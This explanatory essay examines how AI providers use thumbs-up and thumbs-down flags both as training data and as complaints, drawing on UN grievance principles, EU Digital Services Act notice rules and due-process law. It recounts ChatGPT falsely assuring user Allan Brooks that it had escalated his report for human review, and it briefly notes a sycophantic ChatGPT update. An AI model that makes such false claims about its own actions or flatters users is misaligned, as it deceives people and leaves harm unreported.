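# User Feedback on AI Outputs as Both Complaint and Training Data

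## What a user flag is and the two uses made of it

A flag is any signal that someone, usually a user, sends about a particular output of a generative AI system, such as a chatbot, that writes text or makes images on request. The provider is the company that runs the system and receives the flags. Providers usually give users a way to send flags, most commonly thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Users can often add a reason or a comment, and they may be able to flag serious matters through a report form or a support address.

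Providers pool flags as data for training and testing later versions of the system. Some people who send flags want a wrong put right, which requires the provider to investigate their case and reply to them. Both uses often start from the same button, though they need different information and different work.

A rating is a flag that shows the provider only whether the user liked the output. In a complaint, someone tells the provider that an output wronged a person and asks for action. The complainant need not be a user, since a chatbot can give other people false information about someone who has never used it. The remedy is whatever the provider then does for the complainant, such as correcting, blocking or deleting something.

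### The forms a flag takes

In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a joint project of academic researchers and the online marketplace eBay, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found some way to give feedback in 32 of them. The products were free, well known and in English, so we can infer little about smaller providers from this share. The usual format was a yes-or-no vote, mostly with thumbs, often followed by a list of preset reasons, a free-text box, or both. The preset reasons always covered the quality of the output, such as its accuracy or tone, but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content.

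Providers differ in where they direct serious objections. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, users of the chatbot Gemini click "Good response" or "Bad response" and may then pick a reason and write a comment, but legal objections go through a separate menu entry, "Report legal issue". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, accepts legal objections through its thumbs-down button. The user taps it, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". OpenAI also has a separate web form. Users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, can report inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs by email or with the thumbs-down button. According to Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, both users and members of the public can use another form to report content that breaks the company's policies or local law.

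People mostly give feedback in the form that takes the least effort, which is also the form that carries the least information. For *Constraining Participation* (2024), Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of these, 76% had at some time given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 29% had written free text. The survey sought out people who had given feedback, so neither figure shows how common flagging is among users in general.

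People also disagree about what the thumbs are for. When Frik and colleagues gave 13 eBay users a prototype and asked them to report an imagined problem, some of those with a serious problem skipped the thumbs and looked for another way to report it, especially if they thought the thumbs were only for voting. Providers, however, may tell users to report problems with the thumbs. Google warns in *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* that Gemini may give inaccurate answers about people, and it asks anyone who sees something inaccurate to click thumbs-down and provide feedback.

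In a hypothetical case, a dentist types her own name into a chatbot, and it answers that she lost her licence for fraud. She has never lost her licence, so she presses thumbs-down and writes "remove this" in the comment box.

She is complaining, since she wants the provider to act. But from her two words, the provider cannot tell which statement is false or that she is the dentist in question. It also cannot tell whether she wants the answer removed from her own chat history or the accusation removed from all future answers to anyone.

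### How flags train a model

A language model first learns to write fluently by predicting very large amounts of text. This doesn't teach it which of two fluent answers people would prefer. Providers commonly teach it that later, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the basic version, which Cooper and Zafiroglu describe, the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a human rater picks the better one by set criteria. Records of which outputs people preferred are called preference data. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such records to give a new answer a score that predicts how a person would judge it.

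The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. No human needs to read these answers, because the reward model replaces the raters. Whatever it has learned about their taste, right or wrong, affects everything the main model writes.

In that version the raters are usually paid. Users' flags are a second source of data, cheaper and closer to real use, but each flag provides less information because it judges a single answer with no alternative to compare. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how a provider can still use them. The researchers worked at Meta with the heart emoji that users of its chatbot can attach to an answer. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. The researchers assembled a million examples, each made up of the conversation so far,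 the chatbot's answer and a label for heart or no heart. They overrepresented answers with hearts so that these made up a tenth of the set. They then trained a reward model on the examples to estimate how likely an answer was to get a heart.

The main model next wrote four candidate answers to a prompt, and the training procedure updated it using the best-scoring one. Two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, also scored the answers, so hearts were never the only goal. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version trained with none, and its tone was noticeably more cheerful. A reaction that users leave on one message in a thousand had changed how the chatbot wrote to all users, most of whom had never left one.

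Not every flag has such power. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained another set of its chatbots, the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences. The team also tried to learn from five user actions, including pressing thumbs-down and writing a comment, but found such signals noisy even after heavy filtering. To select training examples, the team kept only the thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation. It dropped the thumbs-down and the comment, the two signals the dentist gave, for that purpose.

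Other providers have also used negative flags. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that OpenAI took answers that ChatGPT users had marked as non-factual, added more labelled comparisons, and trained reward models that made GPT-4 less likely than its predecessor to invent facts. Training on flags can also make a model worse. In 2025, thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed to a ChatGPT update that flattered users. The training did not depend in any of these cases on who had sent a flag or what that person hoped would happen.

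### What a grievance process is

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) provide a framework for complaints against companies. They apply to every business but create no new obligations in international law. They define a grievance as a perceived injustice that gives a person or group a sense of entitlement, which may rest on law, a contract, a promise, customary practice or a general idea of fairness. A grievance mechanism is any routine process through which people can raise a grievance and seek a remedy, such as a court or a company's own complaints desk.

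This threshold is deliberately low, partly because small concerns can grow into large disputes if nobody deals with them. Under Principle 29, anyone whom a business may have harmed can complain directly to it about any legitimate concern, without alleging a human rights abuse. The dentist would qualify whether or not the law gives her a claim.

Principle 31 lists eight criteria for an effective mechanism. They came out of a study of five pilot projects, which UN Human Rights Council's *Piloting Principles for Effective Company-Stakeholder Grievance Mechanisms* (2011) records. In plain words, the process should be:

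- legitimate: the people it is meant for trust it, and someone answers for its fair conduct, so that neither side can interfere;
- accessible: those people know that it exists, and they get help with obstacles such as language, cost or fear of reprisal;
- predictable: there is a known procedure, with a rough time for each stage and a clear account of the possible outcomes;
- equitable: complainants have reasonable access to information, advice and expertise, of which the company normally has far more;
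- transparent: the parties hear how their case is going, and outsiders learn enough about the results to judge the process;
- rights-compatible: outcomes accord with internationally recognised human rights, even where nobody framed the complaint in those terms;
- a source of continuous learning: whoever runs the process studies the complaints in order to improve it and to prevent further harm;
- based on engagement and dialogue: the company consults the people concerned about the design, and looks for solutions that both sides accept.

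The eighth criterion applies only to mechanisms that companies help to run. The United Nations' reason is that a business cannot legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide the outcome alone. If a case needs a ruling, an independent third party should give it. *Access to remedy and the technology sector*, a paper from the UN human rights office's B-Tech project on technology companies, recommends the same eight criteria for judging complaint processes in that sector.

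A dentist who presses thumbs-down and sees a thank-you message does not know whether anyone will read her feedback, how long that may take, or what the provider could do for her.

The seventh criterion matters most here because it linked complaints to learning long before developers trained chatbots on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Principle 29 gives a company's complaints desk two functions, which are to settle grievances early and directly and to find systemic problems by looking for trends across complaints. A provider that learns from its flags is therefore acting in line with the framework.

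It is a different kind of learning, however. The United Nations describes regular analysis of the "frequency, patterns and causes" of grievances, after which the institution can change its policies or practices. Counting grievances gives their frequency, but to find a cause, someone has to look into what happened. A reward model trained on thumbs ratings gets the conversation and the label, and the label is the same whether the answer was false or merely unwelcome. Using the ratings for training would meet the seventh criterion only weakly and would not help meet the other seven.

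### One case or one of a million

The two uses make nearly opposite demands on a flag.

| | As a complaint | As a training signal |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider works on | One case | A pool of many flags |
| Whether it must know the sender | Yes, to check the facts and reply | No |
| What the sender gets back | A decision with reasons | Nothing is necessary |
| What gives the flag weight | Its merits | Its number |

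OpenAI's procedures show the difference over names. Under OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, anyone, with or without an account, can ask the company to keep certain information about them out of ChatGPT's answers. Applicants must send links to the chats in question, detailed reasons, a contact address and proof of identity. OpenAI weighs each request individually and may refuse it. A thumbs-down involves none of this, and training does not require it. For its business products, Anthropic removes user and customer IDs from thumbs feedback before using it, as Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains. That protects the sender, but it would leave staff unable to reply if they handled the feedback as a complaint.

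Few people seem to get a reply to their feedback. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 11.2% of the 152 respondents who had sent free-text feedback said OpenAI had followed up. The survey dates from the first months of ChatGPT, and practice may have changed since.

The standard design advice gives providers little reason to reply. Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control*, part of a Google guidebook for designers of AI products, lists two uses for deliberate feedback: a team can review it for themes or feed it directly into the model. Microsoft's guidance also lists two uses, evaluating the system and training it. Neither list includes a remedy for the sender. Both companies advise designers to tell users how their feedback will be used, but Google PAIR recommends this largely because people who see a benefit are more likely to give feedback again, which does not imply that the provider owes them an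 answer.

The two uses differ most in how much weight they give a single flag. In a set the size of Meta's, the dentist's flag would be one example in a million, and a sensible training procedure should not let one example count for much. The merit of a complaint does not depend on how many people agree with it. If ten thousand people had asked about the dentist and given the answer a thumbs-up, it would still be false, and she would still be entitled to object. Ten thousand people disliking a true statement would not make a complaint about it justified either.

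The line is less sharp in practice than in the table. Google says that specially trained teams review feedback, so a comment on a rating may well reach a person. One flag can also serve both purposes. The French provider Mistral has a form for reporting illegal or harmful content that asks for a name, an email address and the reasons for the report, and the company promises a prompt review. Under Mistral's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?*, anyone who reports content also grants the company a worldwide right to use it to improve its services, for instance so that they do not produce such content again. That aim seems reasonable, and many complainants would share it, but anyone who needs the review has to grant the right as well.

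The dentist has the opposite problem. Her provider may add her thumbs-down to its training data, train on it carefully and get a slightly better model, while the next patient who types in her name still reads that she lost her licence for fraud.

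## Receiving the flag: telling a complaint from a rating

The dentist's provider had some excuse for treating her thumbs-down as a rating, since she wrote only two words with it. Allan Brooks gave OpenAI far more information, but its support staff still sent him to the thumbs-down button.

### A complaint that nobody took up

For nearly a month in the spring of 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later read the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, with Brooks's permission. Adler's *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) recounts what happened when Brooks saw through the delusion and tried to report it.

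Brooks first told ChatGPT itself that OpenAI needed to hear about this immediately, and it replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. When Brooks doubted this, ChatGPT said that his distress had automatically triggered an internal alert and that it had triggered another itself. A few hours later he asked how the report was going, and ChatGPT said the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident". None of this was true. ChatGPT could not send a conversation to a human reviewer or see whether any automatic system had flagged it, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler.

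Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team that he was formally reporting a deeply troubling experience. He described its severe psychological impact and offered the full transcripts. After some back-and-forth with an automated screening message, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered about him. He answered that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for the trust and safety team or the legal team. OpenAI then sent a generic message about chatbots making things up and encouraged him to press thumbs-down on any incorrect or otherwise problematic answer. He wrote again with more detail and files of excerpts, but according to Adler, OpenAI still did not engage with the particulars.

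Brooks had described the harm, offered evidence and named the departments he wanted. That was enough for the support staff to recognise a complaint, so a better form would not have helped. Their advice would have turned the complaint into a rating. We can't tell from this single case how often this happens. Adler also acknowledges that OpenAI receives an enormous volume of questions and that many support staff are not equipped to deal with users in crisis.

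Brooks wanted OpenAI to fix ChatGPT's behaviour for other users, so he probably wouldn't have minded if the company had learned from his report, but he wanted someone to read it first.

ChatGPT's false promises matter because people try to complain to the chatbot itself. In Frik and colleagues' tests with eBay users, some participants with a serious or technical problem expected, or at least wanted, to report it in the chat, where they thought they could explain it in more depth. Adler describes another distressed user who believed he was sending messages to OpenAI's executives through ChatGPT.

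An honest provider can either connect the chatbot to its complaints system, so that a request in the chat opens a case with a reference number, or make sure the chatbot says it cannot forward anything and links to the right form. Adler recommends giving the chatbot an up-to-date list of its own features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. This is probably much cheaper than building a complaints system into the chat, and it would have spared Brooks from waiting for a review that nobody had ordered.

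### Who flags, and why

Complaints are harder to spot when more flags of other kinds surround them. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2023) give a rough idea of the mix from a survey of ChatGPT users. They asked the 152 respondents who had written free-text feedback for their main reason the last time they did so. The most common reason was to contribute to AI development, followed by commenting on their own use of the system, reporting technical problems, suggesting new features and, last among the listed reasons, raising social or ethical concerns.

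Most of these people were helping to improve a product, and few seem to have been asking OpenAI to put anything right. That might be partly because of the interface. Cooper and Zafiroglu think the design of the feedback features steered people towards commenting on performance, even though OpenAI had publicly asked for reports of harm. If so, the number of complaints in the feedback box is a poor measure of how many people had something to complain about.

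The sample was also unusual. More than three quarters of respondents were under 35, 63% were men, and 41% had used AI or data science tools in some depth before trying ChatGPT. Such experience was weakly associated with writing free text. The researchers recruited through social media, technical forums and a paid survey platform, and they warn that the results do not represent ChatGPT users in general.

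Among the 78 respondents who explained why they had never used ChatGPT's feedback features, 35% said they did not know they could, more than gave any other reason. The features were also unavailable to people who had not prompted the chatbot themselves, such as someone who hears from a patient, a neighbour or an employer what it wrote about them.

Only about 17 people heard back from OpenAI about their free text. The vast majority of them were satisfied with the response, but the group is too small to support strong conclusions. Of all 152 respondents, nearly half neither agreed nor disagreed that OpenAI had addressed the reason for their feedback, as one would expect from people who never learned what happened to it.

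### One button, two paths or a fork

Providers can receive ratings and complaints through one button, through separate paths, or through one button that leads to different places depending on what the user picks next.

A single button requires the least effort from users, but the provider must then work out which thumbs-downs came from people who wanted help, often without any accompanying text.

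Google gives ratings and legal complaints separate paths in Gemini. The thumbs are under each answer, while "Report legal issue" is inside the "More" menu. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists this menu entry and a request form in the help centre as the ways to object to Google's use of personal data or to ask Google to correct inaccurate personal data in an answer. People who take this path have already told Google what kind of flag they are sending, and the form can ask for whatever the case requires.

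But they first have to realise they have a legal issue. The dentist knows that the chatbot's answer about her is false, but she may well not know that data protection law could give her a right to a correction. Google's own advice on inaccurate answers about people is to press thumbs-down. If she followed it, her complaint would go through the channel for ratings.

The eBay study suggests that serious matters tend to be harder to report. Besides the user tests, Frik and colleagues had 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers, lawyers and privacy specialists, each assess the feedback tools of three products against 11 criteria, such as how easy the tool was to find. Reporting a legal issue usually took more time and effort than giving other feedback. It involved more steps and branches, far too much text, or information about the company's other products. Some menus listed "Send Feedback"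 and "Report Violation" together, and others offered only "Report" without explaining what it was for.

A provider can't investigate an accusation without knowing whom it concerns and what is wrong with it, so some of this effort is unavoidable. But people don't need to read about unrelated products to file a complaint. Those who face the longest process often have the most at stake.

Adding a second button next to the thumbs doesn't solve the problem either. When the researchers tried a flag icon there, some participants couldn't tell how it differed from thumbs-down.

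ChatGPT's thumbs-down button, with its "Safety or Legal concern" option, is a fork. This suits people who reach for the thumbs whatever is wrong, and some of Frik and colleagues' participants thought that a list of preset reasons would help their feedback reach the right staff. The researchers also found ways for a fork to fail:

- Some products sent the flag as soon as the user picked a reason, before the user could confirm anything.
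- Most participants either weren't sure they could pick more than one reason or wrongly assumed they couldn't, so someone might choose "inaccurate" and leave out "harmful".
- Products that offered reasons such as harm or bias did not always show them on the first screen.
- A comment box labelled "Do you have any other feedback?" led some participants to think that it was only for problems missing from the list.

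The evidence is thin because the evaluators worked for a company whose own features were among the products they assessed, and there were only 13 test users, all reporting imagined problems. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, concluded from field research that ChatGPT's design falls short of baseline expectations for reporting, according to MLex's *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*.

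Still, a fork seems the best choice for users, provided the question is about what they want. "Do you want us to do something about this answer?" is easier to answer than "Is this a legal concern?" Users who say yes could fill in a short form with the statement that is wrong, whom it concerns and their own contact details. Everyone else could just press thumbs-down. Non-users would still need a public form, whichever design the provider chose for the product.

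The provider should not treat the user's choice as final. People who report content to OpenAI pick a category, but according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, reviewers sometimes found a different kind of violation. OpenAI then acted on the reviewers' category. Likewise, a reviewer who finds a complaint among the ratings should be able to move it to the complaints.

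### Sorting a hundred thousand flags

A large provider cannot have staff read every flag carefully, so it will probably use a classifier, a program that sorts flags into likely complaints and the rest. Two numbers describe how well it works: recall, the share of real complaints it identifies as complaints, and specificity, the share of other flags it correctly sorts into the rest.

Suppose a provider gets 100,000 flags a week, of which 500 are complaints. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 98%.

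| | Sent to a reviewer | Not sent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Other flags | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
| Total | 2,440 | 97,560 | 100,000 |

Reviewers would get 2,440 flags a week, and fewer than one in five would be a complaint. The classifier misclassifies only 2% of the flags that aren't complaints, but there are 199 times as many of them as there are complaints. At three minutes per flag, reviewing would take 122 hours a week, or about three full-time staff.

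Suppose the provider made the classifier stricter, raising specificity to 99.5% and lowering recall to 70%. Reviewers would then get about 850 flags a week, which one person could handle. The provider would save two salaries but miss 150 complaints a week instead of 50. That seems like a bad choice, because a false alarm takes a reviewer three minutes, while a missed complaint may leave a false accusation in place.

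The missed complaints are also very hard to count. In the table, they make up 50 of the 97,560 flags that no reviewer sees, or about one in 1,950. If staff checked a random 1,000 of those flags, they would probably find no complaints and might conclude that the classifier was missing none. They would have to read nearly 20,000 to find about ten. A provider could test the classifier with less work by adding known complaints to the incoming flags, although these may be easier to recognise than the ones the classifier misses.

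Asking users what they want would help more. Suppose the provider adds the question from the fork above, and 350 of the 500 complainants answer yes, along with 1% of everyone else. Reviewers read all of those flags, and the original classifier sorts the rest. If it is as accurate as before, it finds 135 of the other 150 complaints. The provider misses 15 complaints a week instead of 50, and its reviewers read 3,450 flags instead of 2,440. The real result would probably be a bit worse, since people who skip the question may also write less in the comment box.

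### When a complaint becomes legal notice

Some complaints are also legal notices, which give the provider legal duties or knowledge that matters in law. A complaint can have this effect even if the complainant never mentions the law, and a provider that files it among the ratings has still received it.

A provider's knowledge of a false statement matters in American defamation suits. A private person who sues generally has to prove that the defendant was at least careless, while a public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A provider normally knows nothing about a particular answer until someone complains, so a complaint may be the best evidence that the provider knew about a falsehood when its chatbot repeated it.

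The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI without complaining to it first. ChatGPT had told a journalist, falsely, that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. It held that a reader in the journalist's position could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact, that Walters had not shown fault, and that he had no damages to recover. His failure to request a retraction mattered only for punitive damages, which Georgia law denies to plaintiffs who did not ask for a correction before suing. He would probably still have lost if he had asked.

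Notice was central to the activist Robby Starbuck's lawsuits against Meta and Google. He sued Meta in April 2025, alleging that its chatbot kept making false statements about him for months after he told the company, in August 2024, that the chatbot had falsely linked him to the 2021 Capitol riot. They settled in August 2025, so no court decided how much legal weight his warnings carried. His October 2025 suit against Google likewise alleged that its models kept producing falsehoods about him after he complained. These are a plaintiff's allegations, but they show that a lawyer will look for the date of the complaint, what the user told the provider, and what the chatbot wrote afterwards. A thumbs-down alone would be weak evidence of what the user told the provider.

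European Union law is more specific about what a notice should contain. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries, and Article 16, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide and ask them to store. They must let anyone, user or not, notify them electronically of specific information that the person considers illegal. The form must make it easy to include:

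- the reasons why the person thinks the information is illegal;
- its exact location, such as a web address, and any further details needed to find it;
- the person's name and email address, except in cases of child sexual abuse;
- a statement that the person believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete.

The service has to confirm receipt and then tell the person what it decided, along with how to contest the decision.

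A notice can also end the service's legal protection. Under Article 6, a hosting service is not liable for illegal material that users store with it, as long as it doesn't know about the material or removes it quickly once it does. A notice creates that knowledge if a diligent provider could tell from the notice that the material is illegal "without a detailed legal examination". Knowing in general that the service holds illegal material is not enough, so ten thousand thumbs-downs on answers about dentists would not give a provider knowledge of the accusation against this dentist.

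Her "remove this" would not either. She would do better to send a link to the chat, quote the sentence about fraud and attach a record from the licensing authority showing she has never lost her licence. A reviewer could then see at once that the sentence was false. Whether it was also illegal would depend on her country's defamation law, and deciding that might take a legal examination the provider is not expected to make.

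The link may be a problem, since an answer in a private chat has no public address. A patient who saw the answer can create a link to the conversation, but a dentist who only heard about it cannot. OpenAI's *Report Content* form asks for links "where available", while Mistral's form requires one. OpenAI's form otherwise follows Article 16 closely. It asks for a detailed explanation and, if possible, the specific law, and it promises a confirmation of receipt. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says the company tells people "as appropriate" whether it acted on their report, whereas Article 16 requires a hosting service to tell them its decision whenever it has an address for them.

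### Whether Article 16 covers a chatbot's answers

All of this may be irrelevant to the dentist, because it isn't clear that Article 16 applies to what a chatbot writes. The model produced the accusation against her, and no user gave it to the provider to store.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is nevertheless a hosting service. The DSA does not settle which kind of intermediary a search engine is, and they acknowledge that scholars disagree. They think search engines host information because they store people's queries to improve and personalise the results. ChatGPT does the same with prompts, and it also stores the GPTs, or customised chatbots, that users build and share. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, partly because chatbots store users' feedback. On that view, the thumbs-down itself would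 help bring ChatGPT under the rules on notices.

These arguments may show that OpenAI hosts prompts, feedback and GPTs, but they don't show that it hosts the answers. A complainant could reply that Article 16 refers to information on the service without repeating that a user must have provided it. But the knowledge that a notice creates matters only for the protection in Article 6, which covers only what users provided. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* explains that the EU's highest court has also tied that protection to whether the service played a neutral or an active role. Composing the answer seems about as active as a role can be.

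Winning this argument might leave a provider worse off. If its chatbot's answers fall outside Article 6, hosting protection doesn't cover them, and a court could apply ordinary defamation law to them whether or not anyone had sent a notice. The complainant would also lose the right to a confirmation and a decision.

OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that in practice the company accepts Article 16 reports through a web form, and its report for 2025 covers ordinary ChatGPT conversations as well as search. But the measures OpenAI lists are mostly aimed at users and at material from other people. Its report for 2024 lists closing accounts, disabling links to shared conversations, blocking search results, restricting GPTs and removing forum posts. None of these changes what the model writes, so even if OpenAI disabled the link to the patient's conversation, the next patient could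 still get the same answer.

Two other rules help complainants in the EU, and neither depends on whether a chatbot is a hosting service. People have the right to ask for inaccurate personal data to be corrected, and Article 12 of the DSA requires every intermediary to give users a way to contact it that does "not solely rely on automated tools". OpenAI's official contact point for EU users is an AI chat, though it also lists a telephone number. Brooks's experience is a reason to check how easily someone can reach a person from that chat.

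### What ChatGPT's designation changes

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI counted about 185.6 million such users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to the end of September. According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can answer prompts by searching the web.

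The added duties apply four months after the European Commission notifies OpenAI. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* puts the deadline at January 2027, while PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) puts it at the end of December 2026. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights. It will also have to have an independent audit every year and give outside researchers access to data.

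The August designation does not change whether Article 16 covers ChatGPT, because that article applies to hosting services of any size. PPC Land points out that the general duties for search engines also applied already.

A regulator does gain a reason to look at how OpenAI handles complaints in bulk. Article 35 of the DSA lists the speed and quality of notice handling among the things a very large service may have to improve to reduce its risks. If OpenAI regularly mistook complaints for ratings, the Commission could investigate without waiting for a complainant to win a case.

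The reach of this oversight is uncertain because the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a case for including the chat function in the risk assessment as a "related system", but consider its status unsettled. A false statement about a dentist could come from either function, and a patient reading it may not know whether the chatbot searched the web first.

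## Deciding the complaint fairly

Suppose the dentist's complaint, with her licensing record attached, has reached someone at the provider who handles complaints. That person has to examine it and decide whether it is justified. If it is, that person upholds the complaint, and the dentist can expect a remedy.

Lawyers use the term due process for the rules that make a decision on a complaint fair. These rules govern how someone decides, but not what the decision should be.

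### Six parts of a fair decision

In *Some Kind of Hearing* (1975), the American judge Henry Friendly listed eleven things a fair hearing might include, starting with an unbiased decision-maker. Few disputes need all eleven, and a complaint about a chatbot rarely needs witnesses or a public audience. Six things do matter for these complaints, but a training pipeline provides almost none of them.

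| A fair decision needs | What the dentist should get | What happens to her thumbs-down in training |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | A message with a case number | A thank-you message at most |
| A chance to give evidence | A request for proof, and a chance to answer any doubts about it | The reward model gets the conversation and the label |
| An impartial decider | A reviewer who did not build the model | Nobody decides anything |
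| Reasons | The facts the reviewer accepted, and why | A score |
| A time limit | A date by which she will hear | The next training run, if it includes her flag |
| An appeal | A second reviewer, then someone outside the company | None |

The pipeline exists to improve the model, so this isn't a fault in it. The provider treats her unfairly only if it counts her thumbs-down as a complaint it has dealt with.

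Evidence is probably the most valuable of the six to her. Nothing in the conversation shows that the accusation is false, so neither a reviewer nor a reward model can detect that without the licensing record.

Impartiality is the hardest to arrange, because a provider always has a stake in decisions about its own chatbot. It can at least assign those decisions to people who did not train the model and whose managers are not responsible for releasing it. If a language model is the judge, it may favor text it wrote. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models tended to score their own text above other text that people considered equally good. The experiments used news summaries, not complaints, but the result is a reason not to let the model that wrote an accusation judge a complaint about it.

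### How much process each complaint deserves

The US Supreme Court gave the standard test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without giving him a hearing first. The Court held that he wasn't entitled to one at that stage, partly because such decisions rest mostly on doctors' written reports, and partly because he could have a full hearing later and receive back pay if he won. It weighed three things:

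- how much the person stands to lose;
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong decision, and how much extra procedure would help;
- what the extra procedure would cost the government, in money and in other ways.

The constitutional right to due process binds governments, so a chatbot company does not have to apply this test. It is still a sensible way to decide how much work a complaint justifies. In rough mathematical form, an extra step is worth taking if

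(p₀ − p₁) × H > C,

where p₀ and p₁ are the chances of a wrong decision without and with the step, H is the harm a wrong decision does, and C is the cost of the step.

Suppose reviewers who only read the chat would wrongly reject 30% of complaints like the dentist's, and checking the licensing authority's register would cut this to 2%. If the check costs $15 in staff time, it is worth doing whenever a wrong rejection does more than about $54 of harm. Losing a single patient could easily cost the dentist more than that.

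A user who complains that an answer was too cheerful loses very little if the provider decides the complaint wrongly. An inquiry wouldn't make the decision more accurate either, since the user already knows better than anyone whether the tone was annoying. The provider can thank the user and count the complaint as a rating.

Jerry Mashaw, an American legal scholar, objected in 1976 that the Court's test values procedure only for its accuracy and ignores the dignity of the person concerned. When Allan Brooks complained to OpenAI, a personal reply might not have changed any decision, but it would have shown him that someone had read what he wrote. This is an argument for briefly explaining the decision even when a complaint is weak, as long as it is a real complaint.

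Unlike Eldridge, who could recover his money later, the dentist can't recover patients who have gone elsewhere, so a slow decision does lasting damage. The provider could limit the damage by withholding the sentence about fraud while it decides.

When a social network removes a post, its author can object. But nobody argues against a dentist who complains about a chatbot's answer, because the answer has no outside author and the future patients who would want to know about a real fraud don't know there is a case. A dentist who did lose her licence might send the same complaint with a forged record, so the reviewer should check the register directly.

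On this reasoning, the dentist deserves a prompt acknowledgement, a human reviewer, a chance to answer doubts, a decision with reasons within a week or two, and one appeal. An oral hearing would add little, since the case depends on a document.

### Contesting a machine's decision

Due process developed for officials who decided one case at a time. Danielle Citron, an American law professor, argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that it breaks down when government agencies leave decisions to software. One of her examples was Colorado's benefits system, which made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions after programmers built more than 900 incorrect rules into it. Programmers can change a policy without anyone noticing when they translate it into code, and claimants can't challenge the resulting rules if they aren't able to see them.

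Citron proposed that agencies' automated decision systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, and that hearing officers explain how far they relied on the computer. She also wanted agencies to train these officers about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer even when other evidence contradicts it.

A chatbot can't provide quite the same audit trail. Someone could find and read Colorado's incorrect rules, but no line of code contains the accusation against the dentist. The provider can still record which version of the model answered and which web pages it retrieved, so that a reviewer can tell whether the chatbot repeated an accusation from a web page or probably made it up.

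Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, also American law professors, went further in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). They argued that people should have an individual right to challenge significant AI decisions, in addition to general regulation of AI systems. They sorted contestation procedures into four types by asking two questions. Does the law prescribe the steps in detail, or set only a broad standard? And does it provide only a procedure, or also a substantive right that determines who should win? Four existing procedures illustrate the types:

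| | Detailed steps | Broad standard |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure only | US copyright takedowns | The EU right to contest automated decisions |
| Procedure and a substantive right | US credit card billing disputes | The EU "right to be forgotten" in search results |

The billing procedure seems the best model for the dentist, because a false statement about a licence is almost as easy to define and check as a wrong charge on a bill. US law defines billing errors and requires the card company to acknowledge a dispute within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. The company can't try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime.

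Copyright takedowns show the risk of a complaint process that has detailed steps but doesn't judge the merits. A platform that wants legal protection removes material when it gets a valid notice, and restores it after a valid counter-notice unless the copyright owner sues. It never has to decide who is right. If a chatbot provider handled complaints this way, it would delete true statements about people whenever they filled in the form correctly.

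Broad standards suit complaints that are harder to define, for instance that an answer demeaned a group of people. The drawback is that the company designs the procedure for complaints against itself.

### What the law requires

Most laws that entitle people to reasons and appeals protect them from whoever acts on an AI output, and do much less about the company whose system produced it. Suppose a dental equipment company's AI screening tool rejects the dentist's job application because of the false accusation. She would have far stronger procedural rights against the employer than against the chatbot's provider.

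#### The Digital Services Act

Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a hosting service that removes or restricts a user's material to tell that user why, which facts it relied on, whether it used automation, and how to contest the decision.

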